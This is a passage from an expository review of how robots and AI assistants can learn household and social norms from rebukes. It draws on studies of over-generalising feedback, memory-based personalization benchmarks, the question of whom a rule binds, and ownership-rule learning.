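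These numbers describe the evidence for a rule. Malle and colleagues use a separate number for how much people mind, which runs from −1 for the strictest prohibitions, through 0 for things that are merely permitted, to +1 for the strictest duties. Malle found in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* that people agree on how to rank the words for prohibitions, with "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden". A robot could be almost certain that eating is frowned upon in a library but unsure whether phone calls are forbidden there. Similarly, "I'd rather you didn't" and "Stop!" might be equally good evidence for a rule while implying very different strengths.

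Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used this format with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it through ten places of five types on a university campus. In each place the robot guessed the type, an experimenter typed the right answer, and the robot asked up to three yes/no questions about what it was allowed to do there. It learned that it could talk loudly in a kitchen but not in a bathroom, classroom, library or office. It correctly named four of the five places of a type it had already seen, and recognized four of the five new types as new. The robot never had to act on its rules, and it distinguished settings only by type of room.

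### Changing one circumstance at a time

Room types don't get a robot very far in an ordinary home. Suppose it is half past six in the morning and a robot is putting saucepans away in a kitchen that opens onto the living room, where the owner's sister is asleep on the sofa. The owner comes in and says, "Don't do that." The owner could have any of these rules in mind:

- no clattering while somebody is asleep nearby
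- no chores before eight
- leave the kitchen cupboards alone, because the owner likes to arrange them

To tell them apart, the robot can take the scene, change one circumstance and ask whether the owner would still object.

| What changes | Somebody asleep | Before eight | Cupboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | objects | objects | objects |
| Room: the pans go on a shelf in the garage, away from the kitchen cupboards | fine | objects | fine |
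| Hour: it is three in the afternoon and the sister is napping | objects | fine | objects |
| Who is there: the sister has gone home | fine | objects | objects |
| Load: the robot puts away tea towels | fine | objects | objects |

The hour and the sister's absence are enough to tell all three rules apart. The tea towels give the same results as the sister's absence, so the robot doesn't need both. The tea towels are the safer test, because a wrong guess will annoy the owner but won't wake anyone.

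The robot can easily change two circumstances when it means to change one. Moving to the garage takes it out of the kitchen and also out of earshot, so if the owner doesn't object, the robot can't tell whether the cupboards or the noise was the problem. The same happens if it next handles the pans on an afternoon after the sister has left, because an owner with either of the first two rules would say nothing.

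Changing one circumstance at a time can also mislead the robot when two circumstances both matter. If the owner minds only when it is early and somebody is asleep, changing either one removes the objection. None of the three rules predicts that, so the robot at least has a sign that its list is incomplete. If either circumstance is enough on its own, the owner objects after each change, just as they would if the cupboards were the issue. The robot can tell these two cases apart only by changing both circumstances at once, so if the owner still objects after every separate change, it should change several together before concluding that none of them matters.

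The robot rarely has to arrange these situations, because circumstances change by themselves. Say it starts with a probability of 0.6 for the rule about sleepers and 0.2 for each of the other two. Two days later the sister has gone home, and the robot puts the pans away at half past six. The owner, who objects to about 80% of the things they mind, says nothing. The probability of the rule about sleepers rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.88. If the owner had objected, it would have fallen to 0, leaving the other two rules at 0.5 each. Asking "Is it because she's asleep?" would identify the rule faster, and is worth doing when a mistake would have serious consequences.

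All this assumes that the robot has noticed the sister. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes two ways for a robot to bring up the right rules. It can first decide what kind of situation it is in and then load every rule for that kind, or it can bring up rules for each feature of the situation, such as a person giving a speech. The second way suits the saucepans better, because being in a kitchen doesn't explain what was wrong. According to the paper, machines in 2019 could not yet recognize the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what, in which role and where. Models have since become far better at interpreting scenes. They still have to judge which circumstances matter, and the clearest measurements of that come from tests in which people gave language models written feedback.

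### Feedback about one kind of email

In 2024, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, in *RLVF*, looked at what happens when a user tells a language model, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Unlike most rebukes, this one names its setting. They collected 100 such pieces of feedback, wrote half themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest, and tested each one on three kinds of request. For a user who wants nothing but code in answer to Python coding questions, the tests included:

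- in scope: "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- near scope: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- out of scope: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

Near-scope requests share words or a topic with the feedback, but the feedback doesn't apply to them. They serve the same purpose as the changed scenes in the saucepan table, because a model that reacts only to the word "Python" will get them wrong.

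The simplest method is to put the feedback into every request, along with an instruction to apply it only where it is relevant. This made the model follow the feedback, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed as they were. Stephan and colleagues therefore developed a training method called C3PO, short for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization. GPT-4 first writes in-scope and near-scope requests for the feedback, and the out-of-scope ones come from an existing collection. The model answers all of them as it normally would. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible:

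total = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near scope)

The first term teaches the model to follow the feedback. For each in-scope request it compares the revised answer, y⁺, with the original one, y⁻:

L_DPO = −log σ( log[new chance of y⁺ ÷ old chance of y⁺] − log[new chance of y⁻ ÷ old chance of y⁻] )

"Old" refers to the model before training, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the revised answer twice as likely and the original half as likely, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

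The other two terms discourage the model from changing its answers to requests the feedback doesn't cover. L_SFT is −log of the probability that the model gives its original answer to such a request. If that probability fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss would rise from 0.69 to 1.39. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily these changes are penalized. Of the two, the near-scope term teaches the model where the rule stops applying, because it penalizes the model if it starts dropping its explanations whenever a request mentions Python.

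A judge, usually GPT-4, then compared the answers before and after the change. In the first column of numbers below, 1 means the new answers always followed the feedback much better than the old ones. In the second, 0 means the answers to near-scope and out-of-scope requests did not change.

| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes answers where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in every request | 0.68 | 0.50 |
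| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on the revised answers alone | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| First term of C3PO alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The paper's summary gives the reduction in over-generalization as 30%, but the measured reduction is slightly larger. The unwanted change fell from 0.50 to 0.15, which is 35 percentage points, or 70% in relative terms. However, the score for following the feedback where it did apply also fell, from 0.68 to 0.56. Asking the model to reason first halved the unwanted change too, but the model then ignored the feedback much more often where it did apply, so one error largely replaced the other.

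C3PO learns to apply the rule wherever GPT-4 decided it applies when writing the requests. GPT-4 could decide this because the user had mentioned the boss. If the user had said only "don't use emojis", GPT-4 would have had to guess.

### Assistants with a memory

Those experiments used a small model that is now old. Assistants have since gained long-term memory of their users, so the question is now whether they apply a remembered preference in the right situations.

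*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what can be inferred from rebukes alone. Its simulated users pointed out what was wrong with an answer, without stating the preference behind it, until the assistant got it right. The preferences depended on the context. One researcher, for example, wanted to stress classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and computational ones when writing with Dr. Park. Ten models were each given eight such conversations and a new request, and had to infer which preference applied. Less than half of what any model inferred matched the user's actual preference, and no model recovered more than 65% of that preference. The models often failed to pick out the relevant earlier conversations, although each request named the person or thing that the preference depended on.

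Some of the trouble comes from having a memory at all. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on questions unrelated to what they knew about the user, and on "baiting" questions that only looked related, much like near-scope requests. Assistants scored higher, up to 100, for leaving the user's details out. Without a memory, GPT-4o-mini had no details to bring up and scored above 99 on both kinds. With a simple memory that looked up past remarks, it scored 78 on the unrelated questions and 59 on the baiting ones. With a more elaborate memory, it scored about 38 on both. The memory systems nearly always fetched something, however unrelated, and the models then gave more than twice as much attention to each word of it as to each word of the question.

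*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the example of the boss's emojis. Its users liked jokes, emojis or a nickname such as "Rambo", and asked for help with formal letters to people like a tax official or a landlord's screening company. GPT-5.2 used 41% of the preferences that didn't belong in the letter, and Gemini 3 Pro used 86%. One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Every model could repeat the stored preferences perfectly, so forgetting didn't cause the misuse. Switching on step-by-step reasoning made two models better at applying suitable preferences but worse at leaving out unsuitable ones. A prompt asking the model to be selective worked much better. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's misuse to 13%, while its use of suitable preferences fell only from 89% to 85%. GPT-5.2 still misused 22%.

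*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is the test most like the saucepan table. It has 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and the request are the same in both situations of a pair, but a circumstance differs, such as who else is there, the occasion or the money available, so the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. Eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote their own answers. They used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and got both answers right in 4% to 18%.

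The same models did much better when they chose from four ready-made replies. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66% of pairs this way, against 9% when it wrote its own answers. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when it was given the four replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop.

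These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as "this if you're alone, that if you have company", a sensible reply when one isn't sure. A language model also judged the written answers and counted even implicit uses of the preference. But the gap is too big for these choices to explain all of it. An assistant can't fix the problem by checking whether a memory is on topic. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs, because the topic was the same in both.

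Models can also generalize too little. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models did worse at extending a stated preference to a new case with a similar underlying reason than at applying it to the original case. So the same kind of system may use a coffee preference where the budget rules it out and also miss a case that the user would think obvious. Both errors would make sense if models rely more on the subject of a remark than on the reason for it, though no single study here tested that.

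### How far this applies to robots

None of these tests involved a robot. But robot systems such as FLEX, described earlier, already use language models to interpret corrections, so they may well show the same tendency. A household robot that saves the note "don't put the pans away" could leave the pans on the counter all week.

The robot's job is harder than the model's in these tests, for two reasons. The tests describe the situation in words, including that there is little credit on the wristband, but the robot has to see the sister on the sofa and work out that she is asleep. Most of the feedback in the tests also states a preference, often with the situation it applies to, while "don't do that" states neither.

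Two other differences favour the robot. First, most of the remembered wishes in the 2026 tests were likings for a style, a food or an activity, whereas a rebuke is a prohibition. In the pictures that Malle and colleagues used, prohibitions turned up in more scenes than prescriptions did, so a robot that carries a rebuke into the next room may be right more often than an assistant that applies a liking for jokes to a tax letter. Second, a robot can choose its next action from a short list, which is closer to picking one of four replies than to writing an answer. Lu and colleagues caution that their two tests use different scoring, so the gap between 66% and 9% is only a rough guide. Still, a designer could reasonably have the robot compare "follow the rule here" with "set it aside here" before it plans anything, instead of just adding the rule to its instructions.

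C3PO's method of producing examples might also help, even without retraining. After the saucepan rebuke, a language model could write a dozen similar scenes, such as the sister awake and reading or the robot wiping the counter in silence. The robot could then ask the owner about the scene on which its candidate rules disagree most. To do that days later, it should save the hour, the room, who was there and what they were doing along with the words of every rebuke, because it can't know at the time which details it will need.

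## Working out who is bound by the rule and whom it protects

A robot that saves the circumstances of a rebuke should also save who spoke, whom they spoke to and whose things were involved. Suppose a household robot is about to put a hand-painted mug in the dishwasher and a flatmate says, "Don't do that." The rule may bind only this robot, because its gripper once chipped a cup. Or it may bind all robots, whoever is doing the dishes, or anyone who comes into the kitchen.

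The robot also needs to know whose interest the rule protects. If the mug belongs to the speaker, the rule may protect only the speaker's things. If it belongs to someone else, the rule may be that nobody in the flat should risk other people's belongings. If it holds leftover paint thinner, the rule may protect everyone downstream of the drain.

A rule can be narrow in whom it binds and wide in whom it protects, or the reverse. May mentions societies that let men vote but not women, which restricts who may act, and rules that forbid stealing from one's own community but not from outsiders, which restrict who is protected. Partington and colleagues cite a report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Someone who saw one Mbuti scold another over a stolen pot would learn that the rule bound the person scolded, but not whether it also protected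 villagers.

### Rules that bind one group

Partington and colleagues tested how people decide whom a rule binds. They told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants from two imaginary groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and said "This is against the rule." Participants then judged three more ribbon-wearers: one from the same group, one from the other group, and a visiting creature called a Zorg. The researchers varied how much of the population the violators' group made up. The table gives the share of judgments that each new ribbon-wearer was breaking the rule. The last column gives an idealized Bayesian learner's prediction for the other group.

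| Size of the violators' group | Same group | Other group | Visitor | Learner's prediction, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 28% | 42% | under 1% |
| 50% | 87% | 39% | 48% | 6% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% | 53% | 29% |

An automatic tribal bias doesn't seem to explain why the answers differed between rows. Ribbons were equally common in both groups, whatever the groups' sizes, so such a bias should have produced the same answers in every row. Many psychologists use this bias to explain narrow rules. They hold that people who hear that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones automatically conclude that each group should eat only its own berries.

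Partington and colleagues explain the differences by the size principle, the preference for the narrowest rule that fits the examples. If the rule bound everyone, four violators picked at random would all come from a 20% minority only 0.16% of the time, but from an 80% majority 41% of the time. So four violators who are all Glerks suggest a rule that binds only Glerks if Glerks are rare, but are much weaker evidence for one if most people are Glerks.

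The participants were much more inclined than the idealized learner to think the rule bound the other group. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a prior in favour of rules that bind everyone, but no single prior fits all three rows. The learner would need to start at odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the wider rule to reach 28% in the first row, but only about 2 to 1 to reach 48% in the last. A learner that counted the four violations as one example, and started with a 0.55 probability for the wider rule, would come much closer to the participants' answers, giving 20%, 38% and 49%. Counting them as one example is plausible because one person presented all four in a single video.

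Children lean further towards rules that apply to everyone. In a second study, 120 children aged five to eight saw violators from either a small group (20%) or a large one (80%). Seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the violators' group in 33% of usable trials when that group was small and 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds did so in 8% of trials when the group was small and 15% when it was large. In about 60% of trials, these younger children applied the rule to everybody, including the Zorg.

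These results show that people can arrive at a rule for one group without a tribal bias, as long as the objections they hear all concern that group. The results don't rule out such a bias, and Partington and colleagues don't claim that they do. The researchers add that tribalism may still affect which violations children see.

The robot can't use all of this reasoning, because the size principle doesn't apply when the robot's own actions prompt the rebukes. If the robot does all the dishes, every rebuke about dishes will be directed at it, even if the rule binds everyone.

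The robot learns more when a person does the same thing in front of the same speaker, because the speaker's silence is then evidence, as it was with the blue mug. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that only it is bound and that everyone is. If the speaker's brother puts the mug in the dishwasher and she doesn't complain, though she usually objects when he breaks a rule, the rule probably binds only the robot. If a dinner guest does it, her silence is weaker evidence, because out of politeness she might correct a guest only one time in ten. The probability that only the robot is bound then rises from 0.5 to just 0.53.

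### Whether people hold robots to human rules

Before it has any of this evidence, the robot needs a starting assumption about whether rules for people also apply to robots. Researchers have mostly studied this question with life-and-death dilemmas, and their earlier results conflict. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, experiments by Malle, Voiklis and others found that people were more willing to let a robot sacrifice one person to save four than to let a human do so, whereas Komatsu and colleagues found that people judged robots and humans alike.

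Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, put a similar dilemma to 1,002 American adults. A runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it to a side rail, where it will kill one. Of those who read about a human repairman, 71.1% thought it permissible for him to divert the train, and the share was the same for a repair robot. It fell to 61.8% when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Of those who judged the engineers instead, 62.9% thought it permissible to program the robot to divert the train. These gaps of eight or nine points are at the edge of statistical significance, but they suggest that people become stricter about a machine when they think about who made it.

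Blame also seems to depend on whether the agent broke a norm. In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people blamed agents who broke norms more than agents who kept them, and the difference was the same for humans and machines.

People can apply the same norm to humans and machines but judge machines more harshly. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In the first, participants rated every way of splitting £10 between two people, and earned a bonus for matching the most common rating. The most common answer was the same whether a person or a language model acting for that person made the split, but on the whole participants rated the model's offers as less appropriate. In the second experiment, participants thought it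 more acceptable to reject an unsatisfactory offer from a machine than from a human. They did not object more to a machine rejecting an offer than to a person doing so.

The evidence on everyday manners is thinner, although it is closer to the dishwasher and piano examples. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 36 kindergarten children saw people and robots who had either queued properly or pushed in. The children then chose whether to divert a car about to hit some of these characters, and rated how appropriate their choice was. Their ratings were about the same for people and robots. In a second study, about moral behaviour, children rated saving an immoral human as more appropriate than saving an immoral robot. Children may therefore expect robots to keep the rules while giving them less protection under those rules. However, the studies measure both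 only indirectly, and the contrast between their results was not statistically significant.

Some manners differ for robots and people. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) cites a study in which people found robots more trustworthy when they approached quickly, but humans more trustworthy when they approached slowly. People also stepped back or adjusted their gaze more often when a robot came too close than when a person did. By contrast, *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* reports that the breaches that disrupted a robot's lessons with schoolchildren included irrelevant remarks and interruptions, which would annoy a class whoever made them. The researchers, not the children, labelled these as breaches of norms.

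A robot should probably assume that rules for people also bind it, and that people may judge it more harshly than they would a person for breaking them. Assuming that rules given to the robot also bind people is riskier. Such a rule may exist because of the robot's gripper, its weight or a bad experience with an earlier robot, and the robot would annoy the family by telling them to follow it.

### Rebukes meant for somebody else

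Suppose a father tells his six-year-old, "Don't touch that," while a robot is working beside them. If "that" is a carving knife, the rule protects the child, so the robot can keep using the knife to cut vegetables. If it is a freshly painted door, the rule protects the paint, so the robot shouldn't touch it either. In both cases, the robot can work out whom the rule binds by asking whom or what it protects.

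A rebuke to one colleague can also apply to others. Suppose a nurse on a hospital ward says "Don't give him that" to a trainee who is carrying water to a patient due for surgery. A robot that delivers drinks should treat this as an instruction to itself too. "Don't sign for those drugs" is a rule for people without a certain qualification, so it binds the robot only because the robot also lacks that qualification.

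A robot that overhears a rebuke is in much the same position as the visiting Zorg. When the violators came from a 20% minority, adults applied the rule to the Zorg in 42% of judgments and to a member of the island's other group in 28%. A likely reason is that 28 members of the other group were wearing ribbons in plain view and nobody had objected, whereas nobody had yet had a chance to object to the Zorg. A robot that has never touched the door is like the Zorg, but one that has wiped it down in front of the father without complaint is like the other group and has some reason to think the rule isn't meant for it.

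Infants also learn from rebukes aimed at others. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) describes an earlier study in which 18-month-olds watched an adult do something with an object, such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell, while a second adult reacted either angrily or neutrally. Children copied the action less after the angry reaction, but only if the angry adult could see what they were doing. They had apparently learned that this person would object to the action, not that the action was wrong. Similarly, *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes a study in which 14-month-olds treated an adult's reaction to an object as that adult's own attitude when nobody addressed them. When an adult signals that they are addressing the child, the child is more likely to conclude that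 the object itself is good or bad.

By that logic, a robot that overhears "Don't touch that" should be more confident that the father objects than that the door is off limits to everyone. It can still avoid touching the door when he leaves the room, even though the toddlers might not have.

Other people's behaviour is also evidence. Turner and colleagues showed 44 three-year-olds a film in which four adults opened a box in a slow, roundabout way and a fifth opened it more quickly. The four then approved of the faster method, disapproved of it or showed no reaction. The children preferred to copy the majority in every case, even when the four praised the faster method. The study shows little about scolding, because when the four disapproved, their reaction and their own behaviour both favoured the slow method. But a robot that overhears someone praising a shortcut probably shouldn't conclude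 that the household has changed how it does things.

### Whose interest it is

The speaker's own interest is the easiest to guess, because the speaker is there to defend it. Robots also have to respect people who aren't in the room. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether agents follow unstated norms, such as staying out of someone else's bedroom, returning shared tools, waiting in a queue and turning off a running tap. The bedroom rule protects the occupant, the tool rule protects whoever needs the tool next, and the tap rule protects whoever pays for the water and, in a drought, the whole town.

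Protection can also depend on who is listening. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test for household robots, a robot must never tell one resident's secret to the person that resident is keeping it from, or give a delivery person household items or information about the residents. But it should let in a friend the residents are expecting. It must ask before throwing something away or touching anything private.

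Ownership is where researchers have worked out the step from a rebuke to a protected person in most detail. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, imagine a cleaning robot that picks up a mug to take it to the sink and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The sentence contains three pieces of information:

- an ownership claim: the mug is Casey's
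- a ban on one object: don't pick up this mug
- a general norm: don't pick it up, because it is Casey's

The third leaves unclear whom the rule protects. Perhaps only Casey is fussy, or perhaps nobody's things should be moved. The speaker isn't Casey, which is a clue. Someone who speaks up for a flatmate's mug is more likely to be applying a rule about owners in general than someone who says "that's mine", who may care only about their own mug. The system that Tan and colleagues built doesn't use this clue, but it stores and combines the three pieces.

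### The rule learner

The system keeps a list of general rules, a list of bans and permissions for particular objects, and a probability that each person owns each object. It assumes that an action is allowed unless something forbids it. If it is 75% sure that a wallet has an owner, then the rule "don't throw away anything that belongs to somebody" forbids throwing out the wallet with a strength of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that strength is above a threshold set by its user. An object can have several owners, so the ownership probabilities for it may add up to more than 1.

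When someone forbids an action on an object, the learner starts from the widest possible rule, such as "never throw anything away". It then tries adding conditions about colour, place or owner, looking for a rule that still covers the object but forbids as little as possible of what people have allowed. Suppose the learner is a robot that has permission to throw away a red napkin that is 10% likely to be Casey's, and someone stops it throwing away a red mug that is 90% likely to be Casey's. A ban on throwing away anything, or anything red, would wrongly forbid the napkin, an error of 1. A ban on throwing away Casey's things has an error of only 0.1, so the learner chooses it. If the robot had no permissions on record, every rule that covered the mug would have an error of 0, and a single rebuke couldn't show whether Casey's ownership mattered.

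If someone permits an object that the rule forbids, the learner narrows the rule by adding an exception that covers that object and as few other forbidden objects as possible.

People can also state a rule outright. Tan and colleagues interpret such rules using two assumptions based on Grice's maxims. The first is that speakers leave limits unstated. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", so the learner narrows a stated rule if it conflicts with earlier permissions. The second is that speakers don't state a rule more narrowly than they mean it. Someone who says "my stuff" almost never means everybody's, so the learner doesn't extend the rule to other owners. It can still learn a norm that covers everyone's belongings, but only from separate examples.

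Tan and colleagues demonstrated both routes on Baxter, a two-armed robot. In the demonstration described in Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff*, Tan played only with the red blocks on a table, then told the robot to throw everything away. When it reached for a red block, Tan stopped it and claimed the block. The robot guessed from the blocks' colour, their position and who had last handled them that the other red blocks were also Tan's, and cleared everything else.

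Brawer then told the robot to throw away a red block, and it refused with an apology. When he claimed to be the block's only owner, it obeyed, because the rule it had drawn from a single claim protected only Tan. In another demonstration, the robot was told three times not to pick up blocks that had owners and once that it could pick up a block that had none. From these four examples it learned a rule that protected all owners, and it declined to pick up any owned block.

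The robot accepted what Brawer said, which is an obvious weakness because any visitor could get rid of Tan's blocks the same way. A robot in a shared house would need more than a person's word to change an owner it already had on record.

### A new owner or a new rule

Once the robot knows a rule about owners, it can reason backwards from a ban to an owner. Bayes' rule gives the probability that Casey owns an object after someone forbids throwing it away:

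P(Casey's, given the ban) = P(ban, if Casey's) × P(Casey's) ÷ P(ban)

Suppose Casey is the only possible owner and the robot thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a scarf is Casey's. If its only rule is that it mustn't throw away things with owners, a ban is certain if the scarf is Casey's and impossible otherwise. P(ban) is 0.3, so a ban raises the probability that the scarf is Casey's to 1. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things and knows the scarf is red, it expects a ban whether or not the scarf is Casey's. P(ban) is 1, so the probability stays at 0.3. If it is only half sure that the scarf is red, P(ban) is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65, and the probability rises to 0.46.

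If the robot is fairly sure that an object has no owner and somebody forbids throwing it away, either the robot is wrong about the owner or there is a rule it hasn't learned, perhaps about recycling. Ideally it would weigh both explanations together, but that requires a prior over all possible rules, and Tan and colleagues had no principled way to choose one. Instead, their system looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the instructions people have given conflict with what the current rules predict. Otherwise it keeps its rules and updates its estimate of who owns what.

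Because of the cut-off, the robot's interpretation of an objection depends on how long it has been in the house. If one of its first five instructions conflicts with its rules, the conflict rate is 20%, so it looks for a new rule. If the household starts recycling after 100 instructions that fitted the rules, the robot can attribute each of the next eleven objections about bottles to an unknown owner, because 11 out of 111 is only 9.9%. It would consider a rule about bottles only after the twelfth. With a cut-off based on recent instructions, it would notice the change sooner.

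### How well the robot learned

Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and five had no owner. The robot had to learn three rules: don't throw away blocks that have owners, don't pick up agent 2's blocks, and don't collect red blocks. When the researchers gave it the right answers for every block and told it who owned what, the rules it learned were 99.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 78.7% when it had answers for only a quarter of the blocks, and to 76.1% when ownership was also uncertain. Assuming that everything was allowed gave 58.3%.

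They then told the robot, which started with no rules, either to collect all the blocks or to throw them all away. They corrected it whenever it wrongly acted or wrongly held back. Each figure is an average over 100 runs.

| Task | Mistakes by the learner | Mistakes if everything is allowed | Mistakes if nothing is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect all | 6.30 | 8.75 | 11.25 |
| Throw all away | 6.32 | 15 | 5 |

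Fifteen blocks have owners, so a robot that throws everything away makes 15 mistakes. A robot that collects everything is wrong about agent 2's five blocks and the red ones among the other 15, which average 3.75 because there are four colours. Tan and colleagues compared the learner only with a robot that allows everything. The learner did much better than that robot on the throwing task, but a robot that refused to throw anything away would have made only five mistakes, fewer than the learner. The collecting task is better evidence of learning, because there the learner did better than it would have by allowing everything or refusing everything, although it was still wrong about nearly a third of the blocks.

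The learner also got more information than a rebuke gives. Each correction gave it the correct permission and, where a rule depended on ownership, the correct owner. When nobody corrected it, the learner recorded its own guess as right, which is safe only if the person watching never misses a mistake. Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher who wasn't involved, told Science News that it was an open question how far the approach would scale to more realistic settings.

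The system learns only norms for its own actions. After "Don't, that's Casey's!" it can leave the mug alone, but it can't represent that a guest should leave it alone too, that Casey is free to throw it away, or whether Casey can let others do so. A rule about property binds everyone except the owner, so a robot can't state it fully without identifying both the owner and the people it binds. This would matter when the robot had to decide whether to warn a guest who was about to put Casey's mug in the bin.

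## Telling a norm from a personal preference or a one-off request

Whether the robot should warn the guest depends partly on what kind of demand it heard. If the flatmates expect everyone to leave other people's things alone, the guest is about to break a norm, and the robot should quietly warn them. If Casey just likes that mug to stay on its shelf, the guest has done nothing wrong, though the robot might still put the mug back. And if the speaker only wanted the mug left alone until Casey had finished the coffee in it, the request may no longer apply.

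### Three tests

The robot can separate these readings by asking three questions about a rebuke:

- Waiver: could the speaker cancel it just by saying so?
- Carry-over: would it apply in the same way to other people, including those who have said nothing?
- Duration: does it outlast the occasion?

Suppose a father is on a work call and tells a household robot, "Don't vacuum now." That evening he watches it do the laundry and says, "Don't fold my shirts like that." The next day it picks up an envelope addressed to his adult daughter, who is out, and he says, "Don't read her letters."

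| Rebuke | Can he waive it? | Does it carry over to other people? | Does it outlast the occasion? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't vacuum now" | Yes | No | No | One-off request |
| "Don't fold my shirts like that" | Yes | No | Yes | Standing preference |
| "Don't read her letters" | No | Yes | Yes | Norm |

The father's request in the first row may apply a family norm against making a racket while anyone is on the phone. The request lapses when he hangs up, but if the family has that norm, the robot can expect the same request during the next call, whoever is calling. So the robot should ask the questions about the reason behind a rebuke as well as about the rebuke itself.

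People seem to use something like the carry-over test from a very early age. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* (Liu and Sun, 2018), 13-month-olds got used to seeing an actor choose one object over another of a different shape. When the objects' colours and positions were changed, the babies looked longer if the same actor chose the other shape, which psychologists usually take as a sign of surprise. They had no such expectation about a new actor. They had apparently learned one person's preference and extended it to similar objects but not to other people.

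### A norm that somebody can waive

The waiver test gives the wrong answer when the daughter herself says "Don't read my letters." She can cancel that demand whenever she likes, so under the test it counts as a standing preference, like her father's about his shirts. But it is a norm, and her brother would be right to object if he caught the robot reading her letters.

A norm, unlike a personal preference, applies even to people who haven't said anything. The robot may fold a guest's shirts in any way until told otherwise, but it must not read the guest's letters without permission. The norm is roughly "don't read people's letters unless they let you", so a robot that reads the daughter's letter with her permission is complying with it. The father's permission would make no difference, because the letters aren't his.

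For a rule like this, the robot has to check separately whether the speaker and the person the rule protects can waive it. If neither can do so alone, the rule is an ordinary norm, such as queueing. If only the protected person can, it is an owner's rule. If the speaker is also the protected person, waiver can't distinguish an owner's rule from a preference, so the robot has to rely on carry-over. The ownership-learning robot described earlier could not represent such permissions.

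Some cases are still awkward. A parent can presumably open a letter addressed to a toddler, but it's less clear at what age this stops. A letter to a couple may need permission from one of them or both. Nobody can give permission to read a dead grandmother's letters quite as she could have, and families disagree about whether anyone needs to.

### What an imperative leaves out

In English, the form of a demand mostly doesn't show whether it expresses a norm, a personal preference or a one-off request. Kaufmann's *Imperative clauses* points out that speakers use the same form for orders, requests, warnings, advice, invitations and wishes, and that negative imperatives cover the same range as positive ones. Linguists have therefore looked for a more basic meaning that all these uses share, and two of their proposals have different implications for how long a "don't" applies.

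Paul Portner proposes that each person in a conversation has a to-do list, and that an imperative adds an item to the hearer's. The participants assume that a rational hearer will try to do what is on the list. "Shut the window" comes off the list once the window is shut. "Don't vacuum" is never completed in this way, so unless the words or the setting indicate when it ends, it should stay on the list until something removes it. A robot built on this model would need to work out when each "don't" it heard expires, and if it failed to, it would tend to keep bans too long.

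Kaufmann proposes that an imperative contains an unspoken "must" or "should". Like any "must", it depends on some set of criteria, which might be the speaker's wishes, the hearer's goals or the rules of the house. The speaker has to count as knowing what those criteria require, and the people talking have to accept that those criteria settle the matter. On this view, a "don't" should apply for as long as the criteria require it. "Don't vacuum now" depends on the father's need for quiet, so it stops applying when his call ends. "Don't read her letters" depends on a rule he knows but didn't make, so it still applies if he changes his mind or leaves.

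The second account fits the three tests better because it ties both duration and waiver to the source of the demand. But it leaves the robot more to work out, since nobody states the criteria. Kaufmann also describes a third family of accounts, in which an imperative publicly commits the speaker to a preference. That works for the shirts, but for the letters it would mean that the ban lapsed as soon as the father stopped caring about it, unless he had adopted his daughter's preference as his own.

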